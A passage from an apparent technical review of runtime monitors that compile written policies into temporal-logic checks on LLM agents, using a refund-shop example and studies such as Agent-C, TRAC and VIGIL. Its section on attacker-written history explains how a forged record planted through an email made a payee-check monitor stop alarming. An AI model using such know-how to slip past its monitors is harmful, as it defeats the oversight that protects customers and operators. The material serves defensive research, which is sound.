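| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on 570 examples | 9 of 30 |
| GPT-3.5, operators explained and three examples | 13 of 30 |
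| Gemini, operators explained and three examples | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-4, operators explained and three examples | 28 of 30 |

The fine-tuned model had learned sentences about where a robot was two steps ago and three steps ago, but it failed on a sentence that combined the two. All these models are old, and current ones presumably do better. The test was also easy in one respect, because its sentences already contained variables, so the models didn't have to decide, for example, whether an exchange counts as a refund.

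Cohen and Peled then ran all five steps on 15 of the sentences and compared each monitor with an established tool on 1,000 random traces. They report that 94.34% of the monitors were accurate. It isn't clear what they counted, because no share of 15 monitors equals 94.34% (14 of 15 is 93.33%). The self-test in the fifth step gave the right result for 11 of the 15 monitors and wrongly rejected the other four.

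### Closing the car windows

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) describes a more recent pipeline for an in-car voice assistant. One of the manufacturer's rules is that when the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must close every window more than 20% open.

On the first turn of a conversation, a language model splits the policy into small rules, each with one condition and one remedy. It gives each rule a type, such as "prohibition" or "confirmation", and lists the tools that trigger it, choosing only from tools the assistant really has. A second pass turns rules that depend on the state of the car into a form that a program can run. The window rule becomes:

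| Part of the compiled rule | Value |
|---|---|
| Trigger | the tool that sets the air conditioning |
| Where to look | the tool that reads the window positions |
| What to check | every field named "window, something, position" |
| Condition | greater than 20 |
| Action owed | set that window to 0 |

The compiler checks the action the rule requires against the window tool's actual definition. If the arguments don't fit, the program drops the action and the rule becomes advisory, meaning a second language model decides whether to raise it. The program stores the compiled rules and reuses them whenever the same policy text appears.

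Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's is fully open, and the rear windows are at 0% and 10%. The assistant drafts a single call that switches the air conditioning on. Before anything runs, the program estimates the state of the car after that call and finds two windows more than 20% open. It returns the draft with the two missing calls written out in full and the evidence for each, such as "25 > 20". The assistant adds the calls, and the program simulates the new draft, finds no missing calls, and allows it to run.

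This works well on the example, but the compiled rule loses part of the sentence because it cannot record whether the assistant set the air conditioning to "on" or "off". Under the paper's definitions, switching it off would also require the assistant to close the windows.

As printed, the definitions also keep a rule active for the rest of the conversation once its trigger has occurred, even if the written rule concerns only that moment. The policy lets a driver open a window beyond 25% with the air conditioning on, provided the assistant asks first and the driver confirms. But if the driver asks for a half-open rear window ten minutes after the window rule is triggered, and confirms, the rule would still require the assistant to close it. The software may handle such cases in a way the paper doesn't describe.

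Bouchekir and colleagues entered the system, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the assistant, in a competition with 30 hidden tasks and three tries at each.

| | Average single try | At least one of three tries | All three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 60.0% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| With compiled rules and other checks | 66.7% | 80.0% | 53.3% |

The gain in the last column is one task. The system succeeded on all three tries in 7 of 10 tasks that test whether the assistant admits it can't do something, 5 of 10 ordinary policy tasks, and 4 of 10 tasks with ambiguous requests. A program can check that the assistant asked a question and got a "yes", but not whether it should have asked. The system used 362,000 tokens (units of text a model processes) per try and took 19.2 seconds per turn, compared with 82,000 tokens and 3.2 seconds for the baseline.

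These scores don't measure translation directly, since 25 other checks also contributed to them. But Bouchekir and colleagues point out that the checks do nothing when no compiled rule covers a task, and expect the biggest improvement to come from making more of the policy executable.

### Sentences that don't fit

A translator that always produces a formula will produce one even for R5, "be reasonable about late returns". Li and colleagues prompt VIGIL's translator, Claude Opus 4.6, to answer "Unsupported" when it can't connect a rule to the available events. Ordinary code then checks every statement the translator writes and rejects those with invalid terms. "Unsupported" is the right answer for R5, and the shop's owner can see from it that nobody is enforcing that rule.

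However, VIGIL takes its vocabulary from the run it is checking. If the agent never asks for the approval R3 requires, the run contains no approval event to name. Under VIGIL's formal definition, a missing event matches nothing, so the refund would correctly count as a violation. But a translator restricted to the observed vocabulary might call the rule unsupported, and R3 would then go unchecked in the conversations that violate it. Fixing the list of events in advance, based on the tool definitions, avoids this problem and lets someone read the specification before the agent starts work.

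*QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its translator, GPT-4o, turns each policy into yes-or-no statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", and while the agent runs, a language model decides which statements are true. Almost any sentence fits this scheme, because a vague word can become a statement. For example, "Do not delete critical system files" becomes "not (the action is a deletion and the target is critical)", but the language model still has the difficult task of deciding whether the target is critical.

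In an example they work through, the agent wants to delete a log file from a temporary folder. The guard wrongly marks the file as critical, and another language model overrules it. A human expert later reads the trace and changes the definition of "critical" from "Is the file critical to system operation?" to a condition that the file is outside /tmp/ and in either /etc/ or /boot/. The new definition removes the false alarm, but it also no longer covers the company's customer database unless the database is in /etc/ or /boot/. The printed definition, "outside of /tmp/ AND (/etc/ OR /boot/)", could also mean outside all three folders.

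QuadSentinel's formulas contain no temporal operators, and a statement stays true until the guard changes it. R3 would become "not (refund and not approved)", and *approved* would still be true after the first refund. Unless someone adds a reset, the formula therefore follows the standing-approval reading, in which one approval also covers later refunds.

Yang and colleagues also include an optional step in which experts review all the compiled rules before deployment. They tested how much several other components contribute, but did not test the review. They acknowledge that a flawed translation would make the guard enforce something the policy's author did not intend.

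### How accurate the translations are

Dantas and colleagues' survey reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations by language models had the right meaning. The benchmark uses PDDL, a language for planning problems, rather than temporal logic. A PDDL description has to list the objects in a situation, their starting state and the goal, so it leaves more room for error than R1, which needs two propositions and a few operators. The survey also cites work on planning for its general warning that specifications may have the wrong meaning. The range is therefore little evidence of how often a translator would get R1 wrong. However, the benchmark shows that a translation can be valid in the formal language and still describe the wrong thing, which is equally true of temporal logic.

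Kamath and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write Agent-C specifications for the τ-bench retail policy, then used them to guard a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the ordinary retail tasks. The agent always complied and completed 42.11% of the tasks, the same results as with hand-written specifications. The generated rules therefore hindered harmless customers no more than the hand-written ones did.

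The translator had a good deal of help. People had already decided which facts mattered, and its prompt listed the ones it could query (such as who owns an order). The prompt also included the tool definitions and a complete hand-written rule for cancelling an order, with both the identity check and the customer's confirmation.

Kamath and colleagues note that the generated rules tend to contain extra checks. The rule they print for the tool that shows a user's details adds six conditions, one for each tool that changes an order. Each condition requires the agent to have looked up the user before making that change, and it holds automatically if the agent never makes the change. As printed, the six conditions are joined by "or". The extra checks therefore do almost nothing, because this part of the rule fails only if the agent makes all six kinds of change without first looking up the user.

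A second, more important difference is that the hand-written rule lets the agent open a user's details only if an earlier search returned that user. The generated rule requires a successful search by email but then accepts any user ID, so an agent could find one customer by email and open another customer's details without breaking the generated rule. The ordinary tasks would hardly reveal this, because ordinary customers rarely ask for someone else's details, and Kamath and colleagues report no results for the generated rules on their adversarial tasks.

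Newer studies mostly evaluate whole systems. *PolicyLLM* (2026), which compiles policy text into decision graphs and checks them with a solver, had the highest scores of ten methods on a compliance benchmark, with a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.77. These scores are modest for the best method, but they reflect both translation and enforcement errors.

In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) tried several translators while keeping the rest of their system unchanged. Agents complied less often when the specification was written by a weaker model than the standard translator, Claude Opus 5, so better models seem to help. But they warn that their method doesn't guarantee a correct result, especially for ambiguous rules.

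### Recurring errors

Wrong translations tend to fall into a few types. The table shows what each would do to the shop.

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope | R2 without "always" | The monitor judges one refund and ignores the rest |
| "Immediately before" instead of "before" | R1 with "previously identified" instead of "once identified" | The agent can't look up an order if it sends a message after identifying the customer |
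| Lost exception or qualifier | R2 without "or an existing gift card" | The monitor blocks refunds that the policy allows |
| One approval for many acts | R3 with "once approved" | The agent can make a second refund without asking |
| Invented condition | R1 accepts only a search by email | The monitor blocks Yusuf Rossi, who gave his name and zip code |

Cohen and Peled gave GPT-3.5 a sentence with two requirements: the robot is always at q1, and whenever it is at q3 it can't be at q2. The model made a scope error by applying "always" only to the first. A monitor for past-time operators evaluates the formula after every event, so the faulty formula becomes false when the second requirement is violated and can become true again at the next step. A gate that checks each proposed call would still block the violation, but a supervisor who reads only the final value for a finished log could miss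 it.

In the same tests, GPT-3.5 and Gemini sometimes confused "in the previous step" with "at some point in the past", the second error in the table. This error is at least noticeable, because the resulting check keeps blocking the agent for no good reason.

VIGIL gives an example of a lost qualifier. A policy restricted bulk calendar changes, but the translator left out "bulk", so the monitor raised an alarm when the agent moved a single appointment. Li and colleagues describe this as overgeneralisation because the translated statement was valid and the policy contained most of it.

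Letting one approval cover several actions may be the easiest error to make, because the simplest building block in several systems produces it. VIGIL's precondition form requires only that the approval happened at some earlier point. To require a fresh approval for each refund, the translator has to add a second statement that forbids another refund after each one until a new approval arrives. Agent-C's "before" works the same way. Its confirmation event records the action's name and the order number, so one "yes" to an address change would also cover a later change of the same order to a different address. The car assistant's confirmation check searches the history for a question the driver answered "yes", and nothing in its description stops a second action from using the same answer.

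People make such mistakes too. Kamath and colleagues wrote the version of R1 that accepts only email addresses by hand. Anand and colleagues note that writing formal rules is difficult even for experts. They cite *Little Tricky Logic* (2023), a study of misconceptions about LTL, and an earlier controlled experiment on how well people understand compliance rules in LTL and two other notations. Expert review is therefore useful but does not guarantee that a formula is correct, particularly if the expert reads it next to the English sentence and sees what they expect to see.

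### What a solver can check

Some errors are visible in the specification itself. A parser finds missing brackets, and a comparison with the tool definitions finds references to tools and arguments that don't exist. A solver can also test whether any trace satisfies all the rules together. Kamath and colleagues prove that if an Agent-C specification rejects the empty trace, it rejects every trace, so testing the empty trace once before deployment shows whether the specification would block everything.

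Asking the solver for the shortest trace that breaks a rule is also useful. For the six extra conditions Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, that trace contains at least six changes to orders. Anyone who saw it would suspect that "or" should have been "and".

None of these tests can show that a formula fits the text. Two shop owners might both write "get the customer's confirmation before each refund", though one wants a new approval for every refund and the other accepts one approval per conversation. If a translator gives both owners the formula that requires a new approval each time, the formula is correct only for the first owner. A test that examines only formulas must give the same result for both shops, so telling them apart requires information about what each owner meant.

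### Comparing the formula with the English

One way to check a formula against the policy text is to translate it back into English and compare the result with the original. This can expose an error such as a missing gift card. It works less well for R3, because "before each refund, the customer must have approved" fairly describes both readings. The back-translation can be as ambiguous as the original sentence, so the two can match even if the formula encodes the wrong reading.

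Structured English reduces this problem by limiting the sentences that people can write. In NASA's requirements tool FRET, engineers write in a restricted English that the tool converts to formulas by fixed rules. The DECLARE patterns could serve a similar purpose for the shop, since an author would have to choose between Precedence and AlternatePrecedence for R3. Fixed forms also help language models. When Li and colleagues removed the structured form that VIGIL's translator normally fills in, the share of violations it detected fell from 95.8% to 90.3%, and precision fell from 89.6% to 86.7%. Without the form, the translator more often wrote a flat prohibition where the policy contained a rule about order. But somebody still has to choose the right form, and an author who doesn't know how the forms differ may choose the one that sounds most like the original sentence.

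A third method, used in MENTOR, tests the specification against labelled examples. One language model writes the specification, while another reads the company's manual and writes test traces, labelling each as compliant or not. A program runs the specification on these traces and reports every disagreement with the labels. The first model then either repairs the specification or disputes the label, giving a reason from the manual. A third model settles any remaining disagreements, and the process repeats until the specification and the labels agree or the loop reaches its limit.

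Some evidence suggests that such examples are informative. Cohen and Peled asked GPT-4 for 90 traces that satisfy their test sentences and 90 that don't, and it got 78 and 85 right. It did better when it worked from the English sentence than from the formula. It also wrote mostly correct traces for the two sentences it had translated wrongly, so the examples could have exposed those errors. But 17 of the 180 traces were wrong, and wrong traces will cause unnecessary repairs.

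Anand and colleagues describe agreement at the end of their loop as evidence, not proof, that the specification fits the manual. Both models read the same ambiguous text, so if both take R3 to mean standing approval, the loop ends with complete agreement on a rule the shop's owner never wanted.

### Asking the author about a trace

The owner can settle that question without reading a formula. Take the two readings of R3:

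- Standing approval: `always (refund implies once approved)`
- Fresh approval: `always (refund implies previously ((not refund) since approved))`

A solver can search for a trace that satisfies one formula and violates the other. No trace satisfies only the fresh-approval formula, because an approval since the last refund is also an approval at some earlier time. In the other direction, one or two steps aren't enough. A refund with no earlier approval breaks both rules, and "approved, refund" satisfies both. With three steps there is exactly one such trace:

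`approved, refund, refund`

A program can fill in the details of a case and present it as a story. For example, a customer agrees to a $20 refund for order 1. The agent issues it, then refunds $30 for order 2 without asking. The program asks the policy's owner whether the system should have stopped the second refund. If the owner says yes, the policy can't mean that one approval covers later refunds.

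A third candidate ties each approval to an order number and an amount. Three short examples show how the candidates differ.

| What happens | Standing approval | Fresh approval | Fresh approval for that order and amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer approves $20 for order 1. The agent refunds it, then refunds $30 for order 2. | allows | blocks | blocks |
| The customer approves refunds for orders 1 and 2. The agent then makes both. | allows | blocks | allows |
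| The customer approves $20 for order 1. The agent refunds $200 for order 2. | allows | allows | blocks |

The second and third stories are enough to tell the three formulas apart. An owner who would allow the second and block the third wants the version with order numbers and amounts. If the owner would block both, none of the candidates is right and the translator has to produce another. When two remaining candidates disagree on a trace, the owner's answer about that trace rules out at least one of them, so ten candidates need at most nine questions.

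The method needs several candidate translations, but a translator normally gives only one. A program could ask the model for more, or systematically vary the first one, such as by replacing "once" with "previously" or removing a condition. The errors in the earlier table would be good variations to try. For R1, replacing "once identified" with "previously identified" leads to a story in which the agent identifies the customer, sends a greeting and then looks up the order, which few owners would want to block.

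Comparing candidate formulas can't reveal a mistake that they all share. If the translator has linked the word "refund" only to the tool for returns, then *refund* is false in every candidate when Rossi exchanges his keyboard and gets $3.17 back. All the formulas give the same result for that exchange, so the solver doesn't show it to the owner. To find the mistake, someone would have to check which tools can pay a customer.

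## Deciding what happened in a conversation

Every version of R3 contains the proposition *approved*, but no formula determines when it is true. Suppose the agent proposes a refund and the customer writes "yes, I suppose". Something has to decide whether that reply makes *approved* true or false before the monitor can check R3. If that decision is wrong, the monitor applies the rule exactly, but to an incorrect record of the conversation. The second premise is that a program can make these decisions correctly.

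### Labelling functions

Alamdari and colleagues define a labelling function as one that takes all the inputs and outputs so far and returns the set of propositions that are true now. It often needs the whole history because a word like "yes" means little alone. Yusuf Rossi's "yes" counted as approval of the keyboard exchange only because the agent's previous message had described it. Any mechanism that does this fits the definition, including a line of code that compares tool names, a trained classifier, a language model and a human reader.

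Some propositions are much harder to label than others.

| Proposition | How to decide it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looked up an order | Read the tool's name | Another tool may show the same data |
| The refund is for $20 | Read an argument of the call | The call may list items and leave the amount to the tool |
| The refund goes to the original payment method | Compare an argument with the database | The record may change between the check and the payment |
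| The customer approved the refund | Interpret a sentence and the message before it | "Yes, I suppose", or "yes, but to my PayPal account" |
| The agent greeted the customer warmly | Judge the tone | Two careful readers may disagree |

Ordinary code can decide the first three. Deciding whether the customer approved takes interpretation, but there is usually a right answer, and the agent can get it by asking the customer again. There may be no right answer to whether the agent was warm.

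A program can check R1's *identified* by confirming that the search for the customer succeeded. Anyone who knows Rossi's name and zip code can make that search succeed, so the label means only that someone gave details matching Rossi's. The policy requires nothing more, though the shop's owner presumably wants to keep strangers out of Rossi's orders.

### Vague words inside exact formulas

One of the customer-service rules that Alamdari and colleagues use as an example requires the agent to greet the customer warmly and give its identification number before saying anything else. It has a neat formula:

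`((not other_topic) until (warm_greeting and number_given)) or always (not other_topic)`

The order of events is now exact, and a program can search the message for the number. The word "warmly" is still vague, but checks on the translation can't detect this because the word is now inside a proposition, *warm_greeting*, which a solver treats only as a name that can be true or false. The word "critical" in QuadSentinel's rule about system files was also placed inside a proposition, and it is still vague too.

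If a language model does the labelling, its criteria for warmth become part of the policy. Replacing the model with a newer version can then change what the rule forbids, even if nobody edits the formula. The owner could instead define a warm greeting as one that contains the customer's name and the word "welcome". Any program can check that definition, but an agent can satisfy it and still sound cold.

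A team can find such propositions before deployment with little work by having two employees separately label the same 50 old conversations using the same written definition. If the employees disagree about ten of them, no labelling function can agree with both, and the monitor's verdicts will depend on whose standard it follows.

### Separating labels from order

TRAC, the monitor that Alamdari and colleagues built, uses a language model to label events and a program to evaluate the formula. Their proof that TRAC's final verdicts are correct assumes that the labelling function never assigns a wrong proposition or omits a relevant one.

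The theorem gives no guarantee when labels are only mostly correct, and one wrong label can make a verdict wrong. If the labeller labels a question about somebody's account as an identification, R1's monitor moves to its "Cleared" state and stays there, so it allows every later lookup.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the combination on action logs from three simulated environments. In a logistics game, the agent delivers 20 packages by truck under 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. A cooking game has four rules, one of which is to examine each item immediately after taking it. A science game has five, including a ban on boxing a substance before measuring its temperature. Several language models played with the rules in their prompts and broke some of them. The researchers then compared these ways of finding the violations:

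- A judge model read the whole log and the rules in English, sometimes with examples of compliance and violation for each rule.
- A judge model with those examples also received a correct list of the propositions that were true at each step.
- A language model labelled the steps, and TRAC evaluated the formulas, resetting each one after a final verdict.

They scored each method over 40 runs by F1, which combines precision (the share of its findings that were right) with recall (the share of real cases it found). TRAC with a language model as labeller scored highest in all three environments. Even with small labellers, it matched or beat the largest judge models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which costs far more to run. Giving a judge the correct propositions did not reliably raise its score. The judges' main difficulty was therefore working out whether events had happened in a permitted order,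 rather than recognising the events.

The labellers themselves had the following accuracy.

| Labeller | Logistics | Cooking | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the logistics column, the smallest and largest models are almost equally accurate, so the errors probably come from the task setup rather than a lack of ability. The labelling prompt has the model judge whether the current action satisfies a proposition, but a fact such as "area a2 of the truck is free" depends on earlier actions. Alamdari and colleagues nevertheless call the models highly effective labellers, and TRAC came first in this environment too. Many wrong labels probably did no harm because no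 rule depended on them at that step.

The comparison favours TRAC in one important way, because the correct answers came from TRAC's own monitor and formulas, run on perfect labels from the simulator. TRAC could therefore lose points only through bad labels, whereas a judge also lost points whenever it read the English rule differently from the formula. The researchers seem to have noticed this risk. One cooking rule allows the agent to take the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps, and the English version adds that the auditor must report a violation at the fourth step and not earlier. Without that addition, a judge that sensibly flagged the step where the agent took the knife would have been marked wrong.

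The judges also had to check every rule in a single pass over the log, while the labeller looked at one step at a time. A judge that checked each rule separately might have done better.

For the shop, a bigger limitation is that these logs contain actions such as "load package 1 into area a1", which resemble tool calls, and none of the rules depends on whether somebody agreed to something. The experiment is good evidence that a program should handle the order of events, but it didn't test how well a language model would label *approved*.

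### Where judge models lose track

To isolate the problem of order, Alamdari and colleagues wrote artificial traces in which labelling is trivial. In a typical step, a red oval with the number 19 appears next to a deer. The simple rule required one event and then another at some later step. The complex rule allowed any of 16 branching sequences. Half of the traces satisfied their rule, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

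| What increased | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Smaller models began to fail at about 10 steps and fell almost to chance; frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models declined too, and smaller ones fell to chance |
| Number of rules, from 1 to 20 | Accuracy fell, most clearly for smaller models | Frontier models declined too |
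| Number of objects described at each step | Smaller models declined; frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models declined too |

Rephrasing the rules did not reliably help. The researchers tried writing them in casual English, precise English, and precise English with the LTL formula attached. They did not run TRAC on these traces because it makes no mistakes when the labels are correct.

In the first test, the traces grew longer as the events grew farther apart, so it doesn't separate the effect of length from that of distance. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, and the judges had no tools. Today's models would surely handle longer distances, and a judge that can run code could write its own monitor for the log, which would amount to adopting the compiled check. R3's monitor keeps a single bit, which is as reliable after 1,000 steps as after one.

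### Using predictions to change the agent's behaviour

When TRAC predicts a violation, it can also intervene. Alamdari and colleagues tried three responses: sampling five outputs and choosing the one with the fewest predicted violations, adding an English version of the remaining formula to the prompt, and letting a second copy of the model choose the action. The second copy has instructions to follow the rules but no instructions to do the task.

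Violations generally fell, and the agents earned about as much reward as before. Even the copy that ignores the task did little harm to performance, presumably because it takes over only at risky moments. But the best response differed between models and environments, so an operator would have to test all three. The researchers deliberately chose models weak enough that violations were not rare, so the benefit for a current frontier model may be smaller.

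### How a 2% error adds up

Suppose a labeller is right about *approved* at 98% of steps, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance of at least one error in a conversation of 50 steps is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

If the labeller misses a real approval, the monitor blocks the refund and the agent has to ask for approval again. This happens in only 2% of conversations with one approval, because only one step can be mislabelled this way.

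A false approval is more serious. Under the fresh-approval reading of R3, an approval stays valid until the next refund. If the customer never agrees to anything and the agent attempts a refund at the end, a false "approved" at any of the 50 earlier steps lets the refund through. A labeller with 98% accuracy at each step would allow about 64% of these unapproved refunds. To allow only 1%, it could make only one false approval in about 5,000 steps.

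Most steps in a conversation can't contain an approval, so ordinary code can pass the labeller only the messages that directly answer a request for confirmation. If there are three such messages, the risk of at least one labelling error falls to 1 − 0.98^3, or about 6%. This filter probably helps more than a better model would, although the three remaining messages are also the hardest to interpret.

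Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A customer who writes in an unusual style may confuse the labeller repeatedly, while it makes no errors with most other customers. With an average error of 2% per step, the share of affected conversations can be anywhere from 2%, if the labeller is wrong at every step in those conversations and never in the rest, to 100%, if each conversation contains exactly one error. An attacker can also make errors less random by finding a phrase that the labeller misreads and reusing it.

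### Labels that admit uncertainty

The simplest improvement is to let the labeller answer "unclear". The monitor then needs a rule for counting that answer as true or false, and the safe choice depends on the proposition's role in the formula. "Unclear" should count as false for a proposition that permits an action, such as *approved*, and as true for one that triggers a restriction, such as *refund*. After "yes, I suppose", the agent would have to ask Rossi again, which would take him a few seconds.

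Herd, Kelly and Stolle (2026), in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, go further and replace "true" and "false" throughout the logic. Each proposition receives an opinion, which consists of a belief, a disbelief and an uncertainty that add up to 1. With r observations for the proposition and s against it, and their usual setting for binary questions, these are

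- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Suppose eight labellers read "yes, I suppose", and four count it as approval. The opinion is 0.4 belief, 0.4 disbelief and 0.2 uncertainty. Before anyone has read the sentence, it is 0 belief, 0 disbelief and 1 uncertainty. If approval and refusal were equally likely beforehand, a single probability would be 0.5 in both cases, even though the shop should collect readings when it has none and ask the customer when eight readings are evenly split. The calculation assumes that the readings are independent evidence, but eight answers from the same language model mostly contain the same mistakes.

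Subjective LTL also changes the meaning of "always" and "eventually". Both combine the opinions from successive steps into one opinion about a lasting hypothesis, such as "there is an obstacle ahead", and thresholds turn the result into a verdict. The rule's writer chooses how to combine the opinions, and that choice can change the verdict. In one artificial trace of 80 steps, belief that a situation was safe dropped briefly and then recovered. The rule "always safe" was satisfied under two of the methods that Herd and colleagues tried but violated under a third, which gives more weight to conflict between observations.

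Combining evidence in this way makes sense for a camera that misidentifies an obstacle in a few frames, because the obstacle is either present or absent throughout. It is dangerous for R2, where each refund is a separate event. If 30 refunds go to the right card and one goes to a thief, adding up the observations gives a disbelief of 1/33, or about 3%. A monitor with any sensible threshold would not report that as a violation. Subjective LTL also lacks "until" and "since", which the formulas for R1 and R3 use, and Herd and colleagues have tested it only on artificial traces.

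The shop could still use opinions for a single step. When the customer answers, it would form an opinion about *approved* and use thresholds to choose between accepting the approval, rejecting it and asking again. An ordinary monitor could do the rest of the checking. This discards the uncertainty earlier than Herd and colleagues recommend, but it has to be discarded at some point because the agent must either make the refund or not.

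### Traces with no approvals in them

Even a perfect labeller can't find an event that the trace doesn't contain. Kekatos and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied temporal rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of attacks in which calls that look harmless individually combine to cause harm. They wrote five general rules, each requiring an approval before a risky kind of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out or controlling a device.

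| Recorded runs | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Attack chains in STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Harmless GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

Temporal logic contributed almost nothing to these figures. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval event, and only six of the STAC chains do. The condition "once approved" was therefore almost always false, and the rules amounted to "flag every risky action". Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. In the banking runs, where honest customers also move money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

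Better labelling would not have helped much. In AgentDojo, the user writes only one message, at the start, and so never has a chance to approve a proposal. STAC has an average of 2.6 user messages per chain. When the researchers searched those messages for words of permission, they found some in 70 chains, but the permission came before the harmful step in only three.

τ-bench, whose policy requires confirmations, was different. Its conversations average about seven user messages. In 1,039 of 1,980 recorded runs (52.5%), the user gave permission in words before the agent made a change. None of the benchmark's 26 tools records an approval, so a labeller that reads only tool calls would miss all of these. A shop that talks to its customers is in the same position. Its approvals exist, but only as sentences.

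The attack benchmarks record neither timestamps nor the system's state before and after a call, so nobody can use them to test rules that depend on time or state.

### Labelling by keyword

Even easy propositions need checking. Kekatos and colleagues labelled tool calls by searching the tools' names for certain strings. At first, the strings for an approval included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "Slack", so ordinary Slack tools counted as approvals. Tools that only read data could count as payments, because a name like "get_transactions" contains "transaction". Correcting these errors raised detection in AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and slightly lowered false alarms.

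They then compared the corrected labels with labels that people had given to 54 tool names without seeing the results. The keywords assigned exactly the right class to 47 of them. With the same formulas, the monitor flagged between 26.0% and 43.9% of harmless runs, depending on which of four ways was used to assign tools to classes.

The published list still has weaknesses. The string "grant" marks an approval, so a tool called "grant_access" would count as permission even though it gives somebody new rights. The monitor also treated the agent's own call to "confirm_for_deletion" as approval, which is doubtful because a person may not have agreed to anything.

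### History that an attacker can write

Rules that look further back distinguish attacks from honest requests better, but they rely more on the trace being genuine. The banking rule that flags a transfer to an unfamiliar payee needs a proposition *known_payee*, which Kekatos and colleagues made true if the account number had appeared earlier in the format of a transaction record.

An attacker who can get text into the agent's context, for example through an email, can imitate that format. The researchers added one such line to each of the 403 attack runs that the rule had flagged, and the alarm disappeared in 94% of them. For a similar rule about email recipients, it disappeared in 99% of 203 runs. Mentioning the account in an ordinary sentence had no effect. The false line changes the labelling function's output, so the attack doesn't have to mislead the agent's model a second time.

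Their remedy is to accept an account number only if it appears in the result of a lookup the agent actually made. The planted line is not the result of any lookup, so the same attack failed in every run. Detection and false alarms did not change, so the weak and strong versions would have scored equally well in a test without an attacker.

The researchers acknowledge that the remedy fails if the attacker can forge a lookup or control the tool that answers it. Genuine records can also mislead, because the rule treats past senders as known, so a stranger who once paid the account holder a small sum would count as known.

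### What to record, and who should record it

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event: the time, the actor, the tool, the kind of action, the object, the recipient, the source of the information, an approval number, a session number, the state before the action, the state after it, and how far the source can be trusted. Most of these are easy to record when the call happens and hard to reconstruct later. For the shop's rules, where a field's value comes from matters as much as the field itself.

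| Proposition | Source to use | Source to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| *identified* | The result of the customer search, linked to the agent's call | The agent's statement that it has checked |
| *refund* | The payment system's request queue, which covers returns, cancellations and exchanges | The name of one refund tool |
| *to_original* | The order database, which the monitor queries itself | A payment method quoted in the conversation |
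| *approved* | The customer's own reply, linked to the order, amount and destination in the proposal | A summary by the agent, or text inside a tool result |
| *told* | The message that the customer's chat window received | A draft that the agent wrote |
| Time | The server's clock | A date in the text |

With these records, R1 and R2 need no language model to label events. R4 needs one only to decide whether a message announces the refund, and wouldn't need one at all if the message followed a fixed template with the order number and amount.

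R3 benefits most from changing the shop's chat window to show the order, the amount and the destination next to an "Approve" button, and to send the click straight to the log. A program can then read *approved* as easily as a tool name, and neither the agent nor an email can fake it. But customers who telephone have no button, and some who see it will type "yes" anyway. The shop must either require a click or go back to interpreting what customers say.

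## Enforcement systems for agents and their results

Suppose the shop has a formula for each rule and a reliable log. When the agent proposes a forbidden refund, the software can block the call, warn the agent, ask a person, end the conversation or suggest a different call. Six systems built for LLM agents handle forbidden calls differently, which affects how often agents comply and how often they finish the customer's task.

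### How Agent-C checks a call

Kamath and colleagues give developers five templates for writing rules. In the table, P and Q are tools, and c and d are conditions on arguments, earlier outputs or the database.

| Template | A trace satisfies it when |
|---|---|
| Before(P, c, Q, d) | every call of P that meets c has an earlier call of Q that meets d |
| After(P, c, Q, d) | every call of P that meets c has a later call of Q that meets d |
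| Seq(P, c, Q, d) | it contains a call of P that meets c and a later call of Q that meets d |
| Forall(P, c) | every call of P meets c |
| Exists(P, c) | at least one call of P meets c |

R1 is a Before rule. In one test, a customer named Aarav Anderson wants to exchange a tea kettle. The agent, which runs on the small model Qwen3-8B, first tries to look up his order. Agent-C handles this in five steps.

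1. Before the conversation, it translates the rule into first-order logic. For every time t at which the agent looks up an order, there must be an earlier time at which it searched for a customer and found the order's owner.
2. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C reads the tool's name and arguments, and queries the database for any other facts the rule needs.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and writes the trace as a formula that fixes what happened at each time so far.
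4. It asks Z3, a widely used solver, whether this formula and the rules can all be true together. Later times are still open, so the answer is yes if at least one continuation would comply. Here the answer is no, because the agent hasn't searched for a customer before the lookup.
5. It discards the call, and the model has to produce another.

After the refusal, the model searched for Anderson by name and zip code and then completed the exchange.

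A call runs only if the solver returns yes, so under the algorithm as printed, a timeout at the two-minute limit also blocks the call. Because the solver checks all the rules and all continuations together, it can also reject a call that breaks no rule yet but leaves no compliant way to finish. But it would miss Rossi's dead end, as ContrAgent's conflict check would.

The fifth step depends on whether the model's weights are open. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can intervene while the model is still writing. If an argument has the wrong type, it deletes only that argument. If the solver rejects the finished call, it deletes the text back to the tool's name and makes the same violation less likely on the next attempt. Kamath and colleagues call this backtracking. It needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which commercial providers don't reveal. With a closed model, Agent-C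 therefore discards the whole call and prompts the model again. In both cases, after a set number of failures, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's context that lists possible reasons.

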